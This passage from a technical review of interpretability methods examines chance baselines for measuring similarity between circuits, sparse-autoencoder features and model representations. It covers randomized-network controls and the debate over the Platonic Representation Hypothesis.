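A second, more useful baseline is the novelty of two ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds relative to each other, which was 68 percent. Only the version of the new SAE with seven entries clearly exceeded this, by 17 percentage points. With 200 entries, the new SAE differed from an ordinary SAE no more than a second ordinary SAE would.

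### Overlap as a ratio to chance

Some papers divide the observed Jaccard index by its chance value and report the ratio, often called lift. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses lift to test automated scores of how interpretable SAE features are. One language model writes a description of each feature, and another scores how well the description predicts when the feature is active. The paper ranks the features by score, changes one detail of the procedure, and checks whether the same ten features still rank highest.

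Rewording the descriptions had little effect on the most stable scoring method, which had a lift of about 43. With different example texts from the same collection, the lift was near or below 1 for three of the four methods. The lift between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text, was only 0.68. A researcher who studies the ten most interpretable features may therefore be studying features that ranked highest only because of which texts were sampled, even though the average score over all features barely changes.

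Van der Ben and colleagues use lift to compare results across pools of different sizes, but lift is comparable across pools only near chance. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment. For lists of ten from a pool of that size, the chance Jaccard index is 0.020, so identical lists have a lift of 49. With 2,500 features, identical lists would have a lift of 499. Subtracting the chance value c from the Jaccard index and dividing by 1 − c, as in the conversion for CKA, gives identical lists a score of 1 for any pool size.

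Lift is also unstable when lists are short. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average, and a single shared feature gives a lift of 2.6. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating a ranking as stable if its lift is at least 2. Two unrelated rankings would pass that threshold in about a third of single comparisons, so researchers need to average over many pairs of draws or use longer lists.

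### One behavior, 7,561 analyses

Circuits provide the clearest example of an overlap that is far above chance but still small. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses in a standard test case, completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. He repeated the search with every combination of settings from a fixed grid, which included the rule for scoring connections, the activations that replace those of removed components, the metric, the size threshold and the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and he registered the plan in advance.

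The grid had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring rules crashed every time, which left 15,840, and in 8,279 of these the threshold rule selected no circuit at all. The remaining 7,561 analyses produced 3,218 different circuits. The average Jaccard index over all pairs of analyses was 0.14, and the median was 0.04. Only 1 percent of pairs scored above 0.8.

The model has 32,491 connections, and the median circuit contains 200 of them. Two random circuits of that size share 1.2 connections on average, for a Jaccard index of 0.003. Mahale therefore puts the observed overlap, an index of 0.14, at about 45 times chance. But two 200-connection circuits with that index share only about 49 connections, and each contains about 151 that the other lacks. When the pool of connections is large, two circuits can overlap far more than chance and still be mostly different explanations of the same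 behavior.

The figure of 45 comes from dividing the average overlap across circuits of all sizes by the chance value for one size. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Two random circuits of 10,000 connections have a Jaccard index of 0.18, higher than the observed average. Averaging the chance value over the actual mix of sizes gives about 0.023, so the observed overlap is closer to six times chance.

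Differences in size also lower the observed scores. If a 10-connection circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one, their Jaccard index is 0.001. In 47 percent of pairs, the sizes differ so much that the index couldn't exceed 0.04 even with complete nesting. The median of 0.04 therefore partly reflects disagreement about the circuit's size rather than about which connections matter. Jaccard scores for circuits of equal size would separate these two kinds of disagreement.

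Mahale compared circuits because they might serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires on how high-risk systems work. He converted each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominate and how widely the computation is spread. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73 percent of the time. The two most common statements attributed the behavior to early layers (41 percent of analyses) and to late layers (28 percent).

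Circuit size also distorted this comparison with chance, even when the random circuits had the same mix of sizes as the real ones. Those random circuits disagreed in only 68 percent of pairs, which would make real circuits look less consistent than random ones. This happened because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components of the model and always leads to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, real ones disagreed in 27 percent of pairs and random ones in 42 percent.

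### Low overlap doesn't prove different mechanisms

Two circuits that share few connections may still do the same computation, because networks often have several routes to the same output. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task where a model must copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies and repeating each extraction three times.

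The circuits for rare and common tokens differed in structure, but so did circuits from repeated extractions at the same frequency. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits. The same tests did detect a difference on a synthetic task in which two rules relied on different components.

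Mahale argues that his circuits aren't interchangeable in this way, because they get different examples right. Two circuits agreed on 60 percent of examples, but almost all of that would be expected from their accuracies alone. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the expected agreement, was 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The lowest circuit accuracy was 51 percent, about what guessing between two names would give. Two circuits with random answers would have a kappa near zero whatever they contain. The highest accuracy was 95 percent, where kappa depends on whether a few errors fall on the same examples. Exchanging parts between the circuits, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

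### Best matches between feature dictionaries

The features of two SAEs have no common numbering, so researchers can't count shared items. Instead, for each feature in one SAE, they usually find the feature in the other whose direction has the highest cosine similarity. This search raises the similarity expected by chance, just as a search over many layers does.

The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. The probability that it exceeds t is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among M random directions, about $Me^{-dt^2/2}$ exceed t, and setting this number to one gives the typical size of the best match:

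$$t_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{d}} .$$

For 16,384 features in 512 dimensions, the average best-match cosine expected by chance is about 0.18, slightly below the approximate value of 0.19. An average of 0.25 between two SAEs of this size would therefore be only a little above chance. With the same number of features in 64 dimensions, the chance value would be about 0.5.

SAE directions aren't spread evenly over all dimensions, which raises the baseline further. If both dictionaries concentrate on the same high-variance directions, the relevant number of dimensions is smaller than the width of the layer. One control is to rotate one dictionary at random, which preserves the angles within it and breaks any correspondence with the other dictionary. But the rotation also moves the dictionary away from the directions that both favor, so the resulting baseline may still be too low.

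Li used this control in a test that allowed more flexible matching. He wrote each feature of one SAE as a combination of up to 32 features of another and measured how well the combinations reproduced the connections between features in neighboring layers. The score was 0.57 between SAEs from different seeds, where 1 is perfect. Combinations of randomly chosen features scored 0.003, but the best combinations found by searching a rotated dictionary scored 0.13. The null baseline therefore has to include the same search, as it does for the choice of layer.

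Many studies count a feature as matched only if its best cosine exceeds a high threshold, such as 0.9. For random directions in 512 dimensions, the chance of such a match is practically zero. However, the match rate depends on how the SAEs were trained, which is a separate problem.

Li measured the match rate at nine points during training. Between SAEs with different seeds, it rose to 19.8 percent after about 200 million activations. Between two SAEs that started from the same weights but saw the data in different orders, it fell to 30.0 percent. Narrower SAEs with 2,048 features already had a match rate of 30.7 percent between seeds after about 100 million activations.

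The amount of distinct data also matters. Li trained other SAEs by passing over the same 12,288 activations many times. The match rate between seeds was 0.004 percent for the wide SAEs, which is less than one feature on average, and 0.34 percent for the narrow ones.

A low match rate between the SAEs of two language models is therefore weak evidence that the models represent different things. When two SAEs are trained on Pythia-70M with different seeds, four out of five features have no match. A comparison between models needs a baseline, which is the match rate between seeds within each model, for SAEs of the same width trained for the same time on the same amount of data.

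## Experiments that repeat the analysis on untrained networks

Two SAEs can find matching features because their networks learned the same things, or because both networks processed the same text. Repeating the analysis on untrained networks can separate these explanations. If untrained networks give the same result, the architecture, the inputs or the method of analysis is enough to produce it, so the result is not evidence of what the trained networks learned.

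Interpretability researchers usually trace this design to the 2018 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. For the paper, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. They concluded that those methods can't explain what a network has learned.

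Yona and Greenfeld objected in 2021 that the images confound the test, and used custom tasks to show that some failures may come from the task rather than the saliency method. Binder and colleagues added in 2023 that randomizing from the top down leaves the activations of lower layers largely intact. Strongly active channels still contribute most to the output, so the saliency maps should stay somewhat similar. The newer experiments on language models have the same problem, because randomizing the weights removes what a network learned but leaves much else in place.

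### What each kind of randomization keeps

| Randomized part | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| All weights, as they were before training | Architecture and input text |
| All weights, drawn afresh with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Also the scale of the trained weights |
| All weights, shuffled within each trained matrix | Also the exact set of values, including outliers |
| All weights except the embeddings | Also the trained vector for each token |
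| Part of the SAE | The whole trained language model |

The randomized systems further down the table keep more of what training produced, so an equal score rules out less. If a network with trained embeddings and random layers matches the fully trained one, the result might still depend on what the embeddings learned, but training the layers above them would have added nothing to the score.

### Readable features in random language models

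Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on three randomized versions of each model: one with its weights from before training, one with fresh Gaussian weights throughout, and one with fresh Gaussian weights but the trained embeddings. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

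They then tested how well a language model could explain the features. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each of 100 features per SAE, based on example texts. The same model was then given texts with some tokens marked and predicted from the description whether the marks fell where the feature was active. The score is the AUROC of these predictions, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

For the largest model, the trained and randomized versions had overlapping scores across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomized versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomized versions narrowed as the models grew. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations followed a broadly similar pattern. The Gaussian versions, which keep the scale of the trained weights, resembled the trained model more than the version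 with the original starting weights did, so part of the agreement may come from scale alone.

With 100 features per SAE, the comparison can't detect small differences at a single layer. If individual feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two SAEs has a standard error of about 0.02. But even if a difference that small existed, the score would still be weak evidence of learning.

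The features did differ between the trained and randomized models. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity across the vocabulary, which is higher when the activity is spread over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models, it was usually lower and didn't rise, so most of their features responded to one token or a few. A feature that fires only on the word "Monday" is easy to describe, so its description will score highly.

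### A true finding about the input

Such a feature isn't an error. The description is correct, and the random network's activations really do distinguish "Monday" from other words. Heap and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Suppose a few active concepts or tokens, listed in a sparse vector z, produce the input x through a matrix D. If a layer then multiplies x by random weights W,

$$x = Dz \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z .$$

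The same sparse z describes the output with new directions, and an SAE can recover z from the output about as well as before. Random networks may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network and found that SAEs could represent the output more sparsely than the input. They leave open which effect matters more in random language models.

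A high score on an untrained network thus has two possible interpretations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a false discovery, because the analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. (The name comes from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis appeared to show a dead salmon's brain responding to photographs of people.) Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may instead be faithfully describing a simple computation that random weights perform, such as preserving the structure of the input.

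The right reading depends on the claim. A feature can respond to days of the week even in a random network, but only a trained model can have learned to represent them, and a high average score doesn't support a claim of learning if random networks score equally well. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new title moves the criticism from the autoencoders to the metrics. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs miss what trained models learn.

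Their result also doesn't hold for every kind of data. They cite an earlier study of one-layer language models in which the same type of score clearly separated trained networks from random ones, and another in which SAEs recovered much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork needn't be rare, and it can't be identified from any single input token.

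### Metrics that separate trained from random

Tests with labeled concepts might distinguish trained from untrained networks even if describability can't. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared the trained Pythia-1B with its starting weights in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of each, using 100 million tokens.

Probes trained directly on the layer's activations reached 94 percent accuracy in the trained model and 84 percent in the random one. The tasks included recognizing a text's language, a person's profession and a news story's topic. If guessing gives 50 percent, the random network achieves about three quarters of the trained network's margin over chance. This is less surprising given that the benchmark averages over a text's tokens before training the probe, so a network that only preserves each word's identity still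 gives the probe something close to counts of each word. Those counts are often enough to tell French from German or sports from business.

The SAEs themselves differed more. The trained model's SAEs did much better when the probe could use only a few features, while the random model's did about as well as raw activations or worse. The trained model's SAEs also did better on a test of removing unwanted associations, in which researchers train a classifier on biographies where every professor is male and every nurse female. They then delete the features most closely tied to gender and check whether the classifier can still recognize the profession.

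Karvonen and colleagues found that automated descriptions separated the models only slightly. This agrees with the result of Heap and colleagues, although the tasks differed. In the task Karvonen and colleagues used, the judge picks out whole passages that activate a feature.

The random model even scored better on one metric, which measures whether deleting the features tied to one class worsens only the probe for that class. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the random model's probes start from a lower accuracy. They designed the metrics to compare SAEs on the same model, and a score defined relative to a model's own performance can mean something different on another model.

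The same caution applies to the metrics on which the trained model does better. It does better in probing partly because its activations are more informative even before an SAE is applied. These results support the claim that training makes the labeled concepts easier to isolate, but they don't show how much of that improvement comes from the SAE.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomized the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction:

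$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's directions at random values in one baseline and froze the decoder in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three seeds for one common SAE design with about 160 active features per token.

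| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes that close on every measure. Picking the best of several baselines for each measure favors the baselines, much as picking the best layer favors a probe.

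Their own significance tests also point to real differences. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per variant, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that two variants perform equally. For example, the probing gap of 0.03 between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder is only 1.7 times its standard error.

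Both task scores also need a better baseline. For probing, Karvonen and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.65 on the same layer when the probe read raw activations without an SAE, so the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder do about as well as no SAE. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact, such as the country Paris is in, and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 because it fails completely on the first measure and succeeds completely on the second. The frozen decoder's margin over 0.5 is only a quarter of the trained SAE's. At layer 19, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51, so comparing the two there can't show much about either one.

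The soft-frozen decoder matches full training in editing, but its directions can align with features much better than random ones can. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting point leaves a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can aim anywhere. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any given feature is nearly perpendicular to the starting point, so a decoder direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.09 for the best match among 73,728 purely random directions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an allowed direction has practically no chance of coinciding exactly with a given feature, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which shrinks the free component to 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68 and explained variance to 0.69.

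The choice of which part to freeze matters most for automated descriptions. Descriptions and probes use only the feature activations z, which the encoder computes. Both frozen-decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their features can respond to learned patterns even if the decoder's directions are random. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for descriptions, against 0.90 after full training. The frozen-encoder baseline is more relevant to claims about what features respond to, and it did much worse, with only about 30 percent of features scoring above 0.7.

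Even so, some frozen-encoder features had sensible descriptions, such as measurements and quantities. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any concept by chance. These correlations persist on new data, so they aren't overfitting. If we project two classes of text onto 73,728 random directions, the best direction separates the class averages more than four times as far as a typical one does.

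The paper's strongest evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding the right features comes from artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

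### How many random networks a test needs

Besides the sentiment probe described earlier, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a second apparent result from its randomized BERT. The paper correlated the principal components of each layer with the sentiment of the 300 film-review sentences and highlighted every correlation with a p-value below 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to fall below that threshold, and about five in every hundred unrelated components would reach it. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests to reproduce the mistake in the salmon study. Its revised version describes this as the easy case because a correction would remove the result.

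A correction can't remove an effect that comes from real information in the words. To account for such effects, the paper proposes comparing the trained network's score with scores from B randomized networks, using the same p-value formula as a permutation test. With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. When applied to probing in the same paper, this test eliminated some findings and substantially reduced the size of others.

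Repeating a probe analysis on 20 random networks takes little compute, since each network needs only new activations and a small classifier. But each SAE in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so 20 would take about ten days.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests controls that take less compute, such as randomly rotating a layer's activations. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual neurons because it mixes the neurons together. It can't test a linear probe's accuracy or a CKA score, since rotating the activations doesn't change either one.

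### Matching features between models

Comparing two models can
 also require matching their features, and the baseline has to repeat that step. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether features are arranged alike in different models. For each feature in one SAE, the researchers found the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most over the same tokens. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several features shared one partner. This usually left about 20 percent of the pairs. They then applied SVCCA and RSA to the decoder directions of those pairs, treating each pair as one input.

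SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195 between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. When the researchers paired the selected features at random, the scores averaged 0.009 and 0.0004. This baseline shows that the pairing matters, but it doesn't repeat the search for correlated partners or the filtering. Two networks that share only their input text might also yield well-matched pairs after the same search. The filters could inflate the scores further, since the paper justifies the punctuation filter partly by noting that punctuation pairs lower the scores. In a small one-layer model, though, filtering out randomly chosen tokens left SVCCA at 0.73, while filtering out periods and padding raised it to 0.94, so the increase doesn't come simply from discarding pairs.

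The random pairings also suggest that the SVCCA scores cover less than the phrase "feature space" implies. For groups of 228 and 32 related features in the Pythia models, random pairing gave averages of 0.05 and 0.14. The average size of the correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(n-1)}},$$

which is 0.053 for 228 features and 0.143 for 32. If SVCCA had kept ten directions, the average squared correlation for 32 features would be 10/31, or 0.32. The published scores therefore appear to compare a single direction from each dictionary. RSA uses the distances between all the features, and it found much weaker similarity.

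In an appendix, the researchers repeated the matching and filtering with an untrained network. They trained one SAE on Pythia-70m and another on a copy with random weights but the original embeddings. Only about 1 percent of pairs survived the filtering, and both similarity scores were very low. The researchers concluded that their method detects structure the models learned rather than the sparsity of text.

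The survival rate is less striking given that the SAEs in this test saw only 100 million tokens, and other comparisons of SAEs trained so briefly kept just 2 to 4 percent of pairs. The similarity scores are better evidence, because two such SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at matching layers, well above the scores for the random network.

But comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether random features resemble learned ones. The claim that different models converge on the same arrangement needs a comparison between two random networks, which the paper doesn't report. If both had random weights, including embeddings, their features might pair up well because they respond to the same words, but nothing would make the directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" similarly related in each. If both kept their trained embeddings, some of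 that arrangement could survive, and the comparison would show how much of the similarity between models was already in their word vectors.

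## Re-analyses of the claim that models converge on one representation

The similarity claim with the best-documented re-examination is that neural networks become more alike as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. Four groups retested it in 2026, three of them with largely the same models and the same 1,024 image–caption pairs. They disagree about what the networks share, mainly because they used different scores, layers, sample sizes and preprocessing.

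### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph and its caption describe the same scene, so an image model and a language model that both represent the scene well might place it at similar distances from other scenes. Huh and colleagues report that these distances do become more similar across the two kinds of model as the models get larger.

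In the theoretical version of the hypothesis, idealized networks agree on the distance between every pair of inputs. The main evidence concerns a weaker form of agreement. Shi and colleagues point out that it comes from neighbor overlap, which depends only on which inputs are close to each other. Huh and colleagues computed this overlap with ten neighbors on 1,024 pairs from WIT, a collection of captioned Wikipedia images, and reported the highest score over all layer pairs. The overlap rose with the language model's performance, which they measured by how well it predicted web text.

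### Calibration removes most of CKA's trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and 17 image models. They also took the highest score over all layer pairs, then calibrated it with the maxT procedure. The table gives the correlation, over all 204 model pairs, between the similarity score and the language model's performance rank.

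| Similarity score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a nonlinear (RBF) kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in global measures like CKA came mostly from wider layers and from searching more layer pairs. They propose instead the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are. The Platonic hypothesis implies this weaker one, because networks that agree on all distances also agree on neighbors. Similarly, in a test with 1,024 videos, calibrated CKA showed no trend with language-model capability, while neighbor overlap rose with it for the two largest video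 networks.

Raw CKA scores can't show whether wider models are more alike, and none of the later replies defends using them that way. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the problem on real networks by comparing image models that differed in width but shared the same architecture, training data and objective. On the same 1,024 images, the chance threshold rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

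The claim that the global trend "largely disappears" is less secure. The correlation of 0.45 is well above zero, but it comes from only 12 language models. If we treat those models as the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the calibrated scores are compatible with either no trend or a strong one.

The evidence that networks disagree about local distances also has a weakness. Gröger and colleagues looked at short distances by computing CKA with the kernel

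$$k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

which gives nearby inputs a similarity close to one and distant inputs a similarity close to zero. At the smallest bandwidth, σ = 0.1, raw scores were close to 1 and calibrated scores close to zero. But suppose two activation vectors have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.75. Their squared distance is 0.5, so the kernel gives them a similarity of $e^{-25}$, which is practically zero. If most pairs of inputs are at least that far apart, every model's Gram matrix is almost the identity matrix, and the test has hardly any distances left to compare. At larger bandwidths most model pairs did show significant similarity, although it stopped rising with model performance.

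### Ten neighbors among a thousand images or fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back Into Plato's Cave*, question the neighbor evidence. They find that neighbor overlap falls substantially when the evaluation set grows from about a thousand samples to millions, and that the remaining overlap reflects coarse similarity in meaning. For their main pair of models, according to Shi and colleagues, the overlap with k = 10 fell from 0.135 on 1,024 WIT pairs to 0.008 on 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of web images. This means the two models went from sharing an average of 1.35 of each image's ten neighbors to sharing about one neighbor for every 12 images.

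Chance overlap fell much faster, from one in a hundred to less than one in a million. The observed overlap was therefore about 14 times chance in the small set and 12,000 times chance in the large one. The two models are certainly related, but the score tests a finer distinction in the larger set.

Suppose, for example, that two models sort photographs into the same 100 equally common categories, but their similarity rankings within each category are unrelated. Among 1,024 photographs, each category has about ten members, so an image's ten nearest neighbors are nearly the same in both models. Among 15 million, each category has 150,000 members, and the overlap falls to 10/150,000, or about 0.00007. The overlap falls even though the models have not changed, because the ten nearest neighbors are now a small part of the category and the models disagree about which members are closest.

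In this example, the overlap eventually halves whenever the number of images doubles, but the overlap between real models falls more slowly. Shi and colleagues measured it on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images. With k = 10, each doubling lowered the overlap between image and language models by about a third and the overlap between two image models by about 14 percent. It lowered the overlap between two copies of the language model Pythia-410M, trained from different random seeds, by less than 1 percent. A large evaluation set therefore barely lowers the score when two models agree on fine details, and image and language models seem to agree on more than one level of broad categories. Koepke and colleagues' own figures also suggest this, since a 15,000-fold larger set lowered the overlap only 17-fold. That comparison is less reliable because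 the images also came from a different source, and near-duplicates in a web collection could keep the overlap high.

The overlap stays roughly stable if k grows in proportion to the number of images. Shi and colleagues found that median scores for k = 100 were within 4 percent of those for k = 10 when k was the same share of the images. They then preregistered a test of this result, using models trained to represent whole sentences in place of the language models, and the result held for all 15 pairs. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret unless a paper reports both k and the number of images.

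This also changes what "local" means in the Aristotelian hypothesis. Ten of 1,024 images are the nearest one percent, which would be 10,000 images in a collection of a million. The published trend shows that better language models share more neighbors with image models in neighborhoods of that relative size, but it doesn't show that they share more close matches.

Overlap also depends heavily on the layer. With k = 10 and 1,024 COCO images, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.043 between language models and the middle layers of image models. Using the image models' last layers raised it to 0.144. Even with the last layers, overlap fell as the number of images grew.

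### Agreement beyond the nearest neighbors

You et al. object that Gröger et al. changed two things at once: neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. CKA's trend might therefore have disappeared because CKA depends on distances, not because it is global. To separate the two explanations, You et al. used minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs but can be compared regardless of link length.

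After calibration, the share of common links was still well above chance and generally rose with model capability. You and colleagues take this as evidence that models also converge in their global structure. They then required the distances to match too, by giving every shared neighbor or link the weight

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\ln(a/b)|}{t}\right),$$

where a and b are its lengths in the two representations after rescaling. Smaller values of t demand closer agreement. As they lowered t from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, the similarity weakened and its trend flattened, both for neighbors and for trees.

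These settings are very strict. At t = 0.01, which You and colleagues call moderate, a link that is 1 percent longer in one model has a weight of 0.37, and a link that is 10 percent longer has a weight below 0.0001. Almost any two networks would fail this test, including ones that most researchers would call similar. The flattening at low t is therefore weak evidence about whether models converge in their distances. Computing the same score for two copies of one model trained from different seeds would give a useful baseline.

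Shi and colleagues dispute that the trees measure global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, because otherwise replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. In their comparison on 2,047 WIT pairs, these nearest-neighbor links made up about 88 percent of the links that two models shared, so the tree score mostly repeats neighbor overlap with k = 1.

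That percentage is less informative than it looks, because nearest-neighbor links also make up about 85 percent of each tree, so a random selection of shared links would contain about as many. The remaining links, which Shi and colleagues call bridges, are a better test. Two models shared a median of 1.6 percent of bridges in the middle layers and 3.5 percent in the last layers, compared with 0.1 percent expected by chance. Nearest-neighbor links were shared only 1.25 to 1.4 times as often as bridges. Agreement therefore extends beyond the single nearest neighbor, as You and colleagues argue, although a bridge can be as short as the link to an input's second-nearest neighbor.

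It is unclear whether agreement on bridges rises with model size. Across five BLOOMZ models (versions of BLOOM trained to follow instructions), Shi and colleagues found no rise in the middle layers and a possible one in the last layers (p = 0.058 before correction for multiple tests). The average pair shared only about five bridges in the middle layers and eleven in the last, too few to measure a trend well.

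### How calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues also question whether the global trend disappeared. When the score is the maximum over layer pairs, the layers with the highest chance CKA set the threshold, even if the highest observed score comes from other layers.

Suppose we compare a small and a large language model with the same image model. The highest CKA across layer pairs is 0.40 for the small model and 0.42 for the large one. Both values come from pairs of late layers, each of which would have a threshold of 0.12 if tested alone. Each language model also has an early layer with a high effective dimension, which raises the threshold for the maximum to 0.15 for the small model and 0.20 for the large one.

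| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw CKA | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Threshold for the maximum | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated with that threshold | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Calibrated with the late layers' own threshold | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The large model is more similar to the image model, but calibrating the maximum makes it look slightly less similar. To see when this happens, we can write the calibrated score as

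$$s_{\text{cal}} = 1-\frac{1-s}{1-\tau},$$

where s is the highest raw score and τ the threshold. The score falls from the small model to the large one if 1 − τ shrinks by a larger proportion than 1 − s. In the example, 1 − τ falls by 6 percent and 1 − s by only 3 percent.

Shi and colleagues tested this by comparing four families of language models with the same 17 image models on the 1,024 WIT pairs. They measured each family's trend as the rank correlation between similarity and language-model size, averaged over the image models. A trend of 1 means that similarity rose with every increase in size for every image model.

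| Family | Sizes | Trend in raw CKA | Trend in calibrated CKA | Rise in highest score | Rise in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.024 per doubling in size | 0.006 per doubling in size |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where the raw score rose faster than the threshold. Shi and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction for Pythia, a drop of at least 0.10, but the actual drop was 0.034. Predictions based on their account of the mechanism were more accurate. They forecast the thresholds from each model's effective dimensions, without comparing any models, and combined these forecasts with the raw scores to predict which of two Pythia models would rank higher after calibration. This method gave a prediction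 for 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 predictions were correct.

The BLOOMZ family fits the invented example well. In four of its five models, the highest chance scores came from the first two layers, while the highest observed scores mostly came from the last tenth of the network. When Shi and colleagues calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the BLOOMZ trend returned to 0.80. Separate calibration doesn't correct for the search over layers, but in these data the search added only about 0.00006 to the average chance score.

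It describes LLaMA-1 badly. The same change in method left the trend there at −0.88, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it would stay positive. The layers with the highest similarity were also among those with the highest chance scores, and the thresholds for those layers rose from 0.146 to 0.167 with model size. In this family, chance accounted for the rise in the best score, so calibration did not hide a real increase.

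### Debiased CKA at fixed layers

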